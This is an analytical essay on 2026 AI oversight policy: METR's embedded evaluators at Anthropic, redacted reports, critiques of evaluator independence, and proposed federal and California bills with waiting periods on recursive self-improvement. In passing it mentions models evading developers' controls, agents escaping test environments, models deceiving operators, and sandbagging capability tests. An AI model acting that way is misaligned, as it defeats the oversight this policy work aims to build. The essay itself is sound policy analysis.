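Anthropic has no veto over whether METR publishes its risk analysis, according to a Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can require METR to remove non-public information, but METR can then tell readers that it did so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. For the earlier Mythos 5.1 summary, Anthropic could review and edit METR's text, although METR signed off on the final version. Openly removing facts is much better than editing the text, because readers at least know that something is missing.

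METR published two reports on Anthropic under these terms on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's August account of the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR saw a private version of the account and much other data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

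This is a real disagreement, and it counts against the idea that METR merely approves what Anthropic does. But METR published it late, nearly four months after July 15, when Anthropic had already released newer models, including Mythos 5.1. An early warning is useful mainly before the next model exists. If companies are building models faster and faster, evaluators will have to produce their reviews faster too.

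The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns the most important factual claim in Amodei's case for slowing down, that AI is now accelerating its own development. The companies hold nearly all the evidence on this, so an evaluator with inside access is the obvious choice to check it. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

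Anthropic explained that the missing material "could accelerate other AI developers." That is a good reason to withhold it if one wants to slow AI down, since explaining how Anthropic speeds up its research might help others do the same. A company would also want to hide this information from its competitors. Both motives may have been present, and a reader can't tell which mattered more.

In June, Anthropic had wanted companies' public risk reports to give readers enough information to reach a similar conclusion on their own. That is a sensible standard for an evaluator's reports too, but METR could hardly meet it with most of the best evidence redacted. METR partly made up for this with a table describing what it could and could not discuss. It also admitted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain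 about them. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because a second opinion helps most when the evidence is ambiguous. If the evidence pointed clearly in one direction, an outsider could reasonably take METR's word for it.

When Anthropic announced the arrangement, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need not only access but also expertise and tests that others can repeat. Nobody outside the two organizations can repeat an assessment based on secret evidence. One solution would be to let a government office read the full version, as it could under a law.

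### Karpf's case against the evaluators

Dave Karpf made his objection on September 17, a month before METR's team started work. He argued that private monitors fail without government backing, and asked who would pay the evaluators and how much. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He thought evaluators who earned similar salaries from people invested in Anthropic would not be independent, while those who earned a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff would eventually apply for jobs there.

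The pay gap is easier to close than Karpf suggests. Six evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year, about 3% of the money METR had just raised. METR could not match the eight- and nine-figure packages that Karpf says companies offer top engineers, but it does not need to hire those engineers. It needs people who are skilled enough to notice when something is wrong and who would rather evaluate models than build them. METR's sources of funding matter more than the pay gap, because a nonprofit can refuse payment from Anthropic and still rely on donors who hold Anthropic shares or have close friends at the company.

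Karpf's warning about the revolving door is stronger. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic may hesitate to embarrass it, even without being consciously dishonest. He also pointed out that the field is small. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit whose idea Anthropic turned into its scaling policy in 2023.

He compared the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's books before it collapsed in 2001. Andersen had staff working in Enron's offices, and many of its people moved to jobs at Enron. The comparison is unfair to METR on money, and fits Accenture better. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, whereas METR did not charge for its evaluation of Mythos 5.1.

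After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect the auditors. It also temporarily barred a firm from auditing a company if a member of the audit team left for a top financial job there. AI companies could adopt a similar waiting period for evaluators now, without legislation. That would answer part of Karpf's objection and put little burden on the companies.

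Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argued that METR is not independent or large enough to restrain Anthropic and "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion." METR has never claimed much authority. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its work has become much more ambitious since then, but the point about authority still looks right. Anthropic let the six people in and could legally ask them to leave, though doing so would be embarrassing.

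Neither Anthropic nor METR appears to have answered Karpf by name. Anthropic's rules on shares and financial dependence address some of his concerns, and METR's right to disclose redactions addresses others, but neither gives METR any power over what Anthropic does next.

### How bank supervisors differ

Amodei had cited bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The comparison is fair on physical access, because federal examiners work full time inside the largest American banks, but it is much weaker on almost everything else.

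| | Examiners at a large bank | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for access | The law requires it | The company offered it |
| Who chooses them | The regulator | The company |
| Who pays | Often the banks, through compulsory fees | METR's donors, at least for the Mythos 5.1 evaluation |
| What the public sees | Very little, because examination reports are confidential | METR's findings, with redactions |
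| If they find a problem | The regulator can order changes and impose fines | METR can publish its concerns |

National banks pay for much of their own supervision, so who pays is not the main difference. Banks can't withhold the fee if they dislike an examiner's conclusions. The examiner's independence comes from the law that requires the bank to pay and to give examiners access, which supports Karpf.

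Letting companies choose their examiner can do damage even when every candidate is a government agency. In March 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form and moved from one federal banking regulator to another with a reputation for being easier on lenders. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished its new regulator. AI companies that pick their own evaluators have far more freedom than Countrywide had.

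However, government backing alone does not make supervisors effective. About 65 federal examiners were working full time at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when traders in its London office lost around $6 billion. Anthropic has more evaluators per employee, with six from METR, but this comparison overstates METR's coverage because most of a bank's employees work in branches, while a much larger share of Anthropic's build AI. The examiners did not catch the trades in time to prevent the loss, but American and British regulators then fined the bank about $920 million. If METR's team missed something equally serious, or found it and Anthropic ignored the finding, METR could only write about it.

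METR has to rely on publicity, so it loses some of its influence with every fact it has to redact. A bank examiner, by contrast, can keep everything secret and still force a bank to change.

Karpf is therefore right that embedded evaluators are a poor substitute for state supervision, but he goes too far in suggesting that they are useless without it. METR told the public that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, which nobody outside the company could judge before. If Congress later requires evaluators, METR will also have learned how to do the work. But the evaluators lack a standard written by somebody other than Anthropic and an agency that can act on their findings.

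### Cantwell's framework and Cato's reply

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed both on October 7, eight days after the companies signed the accord. Her six-point framework is a list of principles rather than a bill. Roll Call contrasted it with the preference of the White House and some Republicans for voluntary standards, and said it could set the tone for the committee if Democrats won the Senate and Cantwell became chair again. She was not part of the talks on Thune's bill.

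Under her plan, NIST, the federal measurement agency, would write safety standards for frontier models and update them as the risks changed. The standards would cover catastrophic risks such as loss of control and agents that escape from secure test environments. Models that have dangerous abilities, or that can improve themselves in ways that might get around safety controls, would face closer review. Open-source models would have to meet standards too.

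Government and outside experts would test these models continuously, and independent auditors would check whether companies complied with the federal standards. A committee aide said national security specialists would be best placed to test whether a model could help design a nuclear or biological weapon, while private evaluators might know more about agents that deceive their operators. Companies would also have to disclose risks and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

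Under the accord, a company decides what its controls should achieve, and its evaluator checks whether they achieve it. Cantwell's auditors would instead check the company against a standard written by NIST. In the earlier example, a filter that blocked 60% of dangerous requests, as designed, would still fail if NIST required 99%.

Cantwell's proposal is close to what Amodei asked the Senate for in 2023, when he too wanted compulsory tests and suggested NIST as the overseer. It is also a change for her, since earlier in 2026 she cosponsored a bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would have had NIST's AI center develop voluntary testing standards.

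The biggest gap is enforcement, because Cantwell did not say who could stop a company that failed the standard. The aide said that penalties could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation, but that senators would settle this when they turned the framework into one or more bills. NIST does not normally punish anyone, so Congress would have to give it new powers or ask another agency to enforce its standards.

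The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied two days later. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) accepted that a federal framework could be good for consumers and industry, but only if it was a "unifying, preemptive statute". He argued that experience with other digital technologies had shown that a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

This response to a plan for federal testing is much friendlier than one might expect from libertarians, and it is close to Cruz's position. As in 2025, the complaint about a patchwork is more convincing for startups than for frontier developers. CSIS found that four measures recur in American state bills and foreign rules for frontier developers, so a developer that prepares for one law has already done some of the work for the next.

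Cantwell had said in September that she would not accept a weak federal law that overrides state laws. Cato did not ask for a weak one, which leaves some room for a deal. Congress could override state rules on frontier models in exchange for federal standards at least as strong, roughly as Anthropic had proposed in June. Cantwell's side would have to trust that the federal standards would stay strong after the state laws were gone, and Cruz's side would have to accept binding tests that the White House did not want.

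## November and December 2026: Anthropic's five principles and Congress's own bills

On October 16, a week after Cato's reply to Cantwell, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing a confidential draft bill to congressional offices. Anthropic had said publicly that Congress should override state AI laws only in exchange for strong federal rules, and the draft was the first chance for outsiders to see which rules its lobbyists would accept. About six weeks later, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Amodei published a second essay on pacing, in which he asked for much more.

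### The leaked draft

The draft put the Commerce Department in charge but gave it little power to stop a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

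Those figures come from California's laws, where they help define the risks a company has to assess and write about. They make sense for that purpose, but they are much more restrictive as a condition for an emergency order, with the word "imminent" added. Amodei warned in September that agents might be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months, and a judge could reasonably find that a danger 6 months away is not imminent.

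Commerce also could not issue the order itself. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

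The evaluators could certify their own qualifications, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The payment rule would not prevent this, because evaluators would still want to be hired again. Anthropic had acknowledged this risk in June.

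The draft would have overridden California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported, but not child safety laws. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what makes a model safe, so only another act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim did say the draft had better provisions than its main rival in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

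Anthropic's June framework had called for "surgical" preemption. It also offered several ways to stop a release, and the drafters chose the one that best protected the companies.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted at length by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft turned the June framework into legislative language for a few offices that had asked to see it. It left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas like pacing were too new to write into a bill. He thought courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever did.

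The worry about abuse is reasonable, since a Commerce order in June had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models under no published standard. But Cimino compared the procedure he wanted to emergency powers in workplace safety, and Mowshowitz replied that those powers are stronger than Cimino implied. The labor secretary can ask a judge for a temporary restraining order against an imminent danger, and the judge can grant it before the employer hears about it. Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterward, which is the better order when a mistake may be irreversible. A stop that expired within days unless a judge extended it would also protect Anthropic better than the June arrangement did.

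Cimino conceded that the language on state laws needed work. He said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of the draft.

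Anthropic's accounts of the draft are hard to reconcile. In October a spokesperson said it represented the June proposals, which were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". On December 7, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said that his team had gone beyond its intended task and made mistakes, and that he had not read the text himself. He described it as less than a formal bill. The draft covered the policy he had spent the year arguing for in public, so he had reason to read it, even though the chief executive of a large company can't read everything. Congressional staff also have good reason to treat whatever a company's lobbyists give them as its real position.

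### Five principles for a law

Amodei published his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30. He called it an "early outline" of legislation and listed five principles. He also described steps Anthropic had taken toward following them voluntarily, which he hoped to formalize over time. The table adds details from Anthropic's June framework to the first two principles.

| Principle | What a law would require | What Anthropic does now | What is missing |
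|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks of their models and publish the results | Publishes a safety framework, system cards and risk reports | Little; California and New York already require part of this |
| Testing and auditing | Tests for catastrophic risks, with independent review | Tests its own models and invites outsiders to check them | A regulator that can act on a bad result |
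| Embedded evaluators | Examiners with employee-like access at every frontier company | Has hosted a METR team since October | A right to stay if Anthropic wants them to leave |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successors | Waits 14 days | 46 to 76 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Slower growth of capabilities across the industry | Has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | A lasting limit, and rivals that have to follow it |

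Anthropic comes closest to following its own proposals where they burden it least. The first three principles mostly add paperwork and outside visitors, while the last two slow the company down as it races its competitors.

The essay also departed from the leaked draft on state laws. Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Obeying the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both points. He would let Congress override state rules for frontier AI only on the specific issues a federal law already covers.

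### The 14-day wait

Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. After a company finished training a frontier model, its researchers would have to keep using older models to develop the next one until the waiting period ended. He said AI could not yet build its successors without human intervention but might be able to "in the near future". His co-founder Jack Clark thought that could happen in 2027, according to Hashim.

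*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes the gap between Anthropic's wait and the one Amodei recommended to pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

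A company that waits to use a new model loses much less time than the wait lasts, because the older model is still very useful. Suppose the older model lets researchers work 1.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and the new one would let them work twice as fast. During a 60-day wait, they do work that would have taken 54 days with the new model, so they lose 6 days. During a 14-day wait, they lose about a day and a half.

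Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how fast AI might advance. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two. At the 60-day wait's rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

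Nobody has seen AI reach superintelligence, so the exact figures deserve little trust. The explanation given for the small effect is more convincing, since it depends only on each model being slightly better than the last. If a new model were a huge improvement, keeping it out of research would delay the company much more. The wait would therefore have the most effect during the sudden jumps that Amodei fears.

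The 14-day wait may be more useful as time for testing than as a delay. METR had ten business days, also two weeks, with Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic gave evaluators a new model on the first day of the wait, they could finish a similar review before the model began helping to build another.

Anthropic can still shorten or drop the wait. As of December 2, it had not yet added the wait to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it last updated on July 8. It can also change that policy easily, having published three versions in the ten weeks up to July 8. Putting the wait into its SB 53 safety plan would be a stronger commitment, because California could then enforce it.

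### Six weeks without a training run

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The company had already held back one frontier model from full internal use and recently paused the general release of new ones.

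During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is a poor guide to how serious the issues were, since one could be outdated software and another could give an attacker access to the model weights. Even so, this is a fairly good answer to Amodei's old question about what a company would do with extra time. The work required only people who would otherwise have been busy with the next model, not a breakthrough in alignment research.

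Investors showed no clear sign of objecting. Anthropic had begun trading on the Nasdaq earlier in November, and its shares had fallen below the initial price of $83 the week before the essay. On the morning of November 30 they were up about 8%, at $98.85. Other news could have moved the price, but the rise gives little reason to think shareholders would have strongly opposed a longer wait.

This is also a one-time delay. Anthropic can make up some of the time later with more chips or better algorithms, and it has not promised to delay the model after this one.

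### Whether rivals will follow

Amodei's case for acting alone rests on his "race to the top", which he explains in the second essay. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

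Mowshowitz liked this but warned that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices even if they don't care about them, so rivals may misjudge what recruits want. He thought the effects were usually good anyway. Recruitment should work best at spreading practices that staff can see and companies can easily adopt, such as publishing research. A researcher choosing between two offers may be less impressed by a rule that makes staff wait 60 days to use the company's best model.

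Mowshowitz's more serious objection is to Anthropic being a leading company. Amodei admitted that leading makes the race to the top work better but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one toward safety and one toward superintelligence. If Anthropic's own safety practices are "woefully inadequate", as he believes, accelerating the field to spread them is a bad trade, especially since Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still influence others.

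This disagreement is mostly about how hard the problem is. Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small through careful training, testing and security, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but complained that Amodei asserts the rest without argument. The evidence from 2026 partly supports both of them. The faults behind July's attack look like ones that better training and containment could reduce, but nobody has yet had to control a system that can build its successor.

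### How to measure the speed of AI

A law that limits how fast AI improves needs a way to measure improvement. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

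This is awkward for existing legislation. California's SB 53 and the bill by Hawley and Blumenthal both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define frontier models. A company that has trained one model above that threshold still has duties in California, but a rule that applies model by model could miss some of the world's most capable systems. Anthropic's June framework used a threshold ten times lower, which would cover more of them for a while.

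A cap on training operations would also weaken faster than Amodei's 2023 testimony implied. He said algorithms roughly doubled in efficiency every year, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated a sixfold annual gain.

The obvious alternative is to test what models can do. One common measure is the length of the tasks that a model can reliably complete on its own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites this measure as evidence that progress is accelerating. Suppose the longest such task for a company's models doubles from 8 hours to 16 in four months. A law that allowed one doubling every eight months would make the company wait another four months before going beyond 16 hours.

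Anthropic reported in the same article that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. METR later found that AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Both can be true, because the amount of code engineers write can grow faster than the models improve. But a regulator who relied on the first figure would think the loop had gone much further than one who relied on the second.

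Companies could also game capability tests by not trying very hard to get the best performance out of a model near the limit. Evaluators inside the company could help catch this by running the tests themselves and checking whether staff get better results in their daily work than the tests show.

Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A different kind of limit could therefore cap the total computing a company uses for research, rather than the computing used to train any one model. Researchers need chips to discover better algorithms, so such a limit would also slow algorithmic progress.

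### The election and the three bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale (November 2026) wrote in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The AI policy publication Transformer (November 2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Campaign groups that favored AI safety had done well, and those backed by the industry had done poorly.

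By December 4 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer (December 2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor or status | Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
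| Standards | No binding federal safety standards | An advanced model needs approval before release | The government can require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Blocking a model | The government can block dangerous models | The government can block dangerous models, and withhold approval | The government can block dangerous models |
| State laws | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |

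The agreement on state laws is the clearest change from earlier in the year. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced in July would still have overridden SB 53 and similar laws, according to Hashim's description in October. Trahan dropped that override in her revision, and Amodei did the same for most areas in his November essay. Republicans like Cruz, who wanted preemption most, are now less likely to get it and so have less reason to vote for a bill.

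The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's five principles. It would put evaluators who work for the government inside AI companies, which would address most of Karpf's objection to METR. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face would have a much simpler claim against OpenAI under this rule than under hacking laws that depend on intent.

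The bill's main weakness is timing, since most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, ten months after the end of the period in which Amodei expected agents capable of taking over the internet. The waiting period would be a good measure to start earlier because it needs only a date on which training ended and a way to check who used the model afterward.

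Schiff's approval requirement is tougher than anything Anthropic has proposed. He is also a sponsor of the antitrust bill, which would let companies agree on delays among themselves. The FRONTIER Act would leave the choice of safety standards largely to others, so its power to block models could raise the same question as Anthropic's framework about how much danger is too much.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills when the new Congress meets. Any of them would probably still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails if they kept the United States close to China, but on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Amodei argued that America has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to slow China down. He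 asked Congress to pass three bills on chip controls through the annual defense bill, which becomes law much more often than AI safety bills do.

Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas on AI without the president, and WilmerHale expects both. A committee could use them to ask for evidence that companies have kept from the public, including the material Anthropic removed from METR's report. Cantwell, who wants mandatory federal standards, is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee again.

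California may act sooner. On December 8 State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill contains a waiting period much like Amodei's. It would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. For a set time after last changing a model's weights, a company could test the model and sell access to it but could not use it to automate frontier research. The bill would also cap the share of a company's computing that goes to such research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, an advocacy group.

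A speed limit is hard to write. Starting the waiting period at the last change to the weights prevents a company from declaring a model finished and then continuing to improve it. But a company that finds a safety flaw on the 50th day would have to restart the wait if it retrained the model to fix it, so it might prefer to leave the flaw alone. An exception for safety fixes would help if somebody outside the company decided what counts as one. The cap on computing has a simpler gap, because a company that doubles its supply of chips can double its research and keep the same percentage.

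SB 27's limits would begin on April 1, 2027. That date looks optimistic, because California's legislators usually finish their major bills in September. If Congress had passed the draft that Anthropic's lobbyists were circulating in October, federal law would probably have overridden SB 27 before it could take effect.
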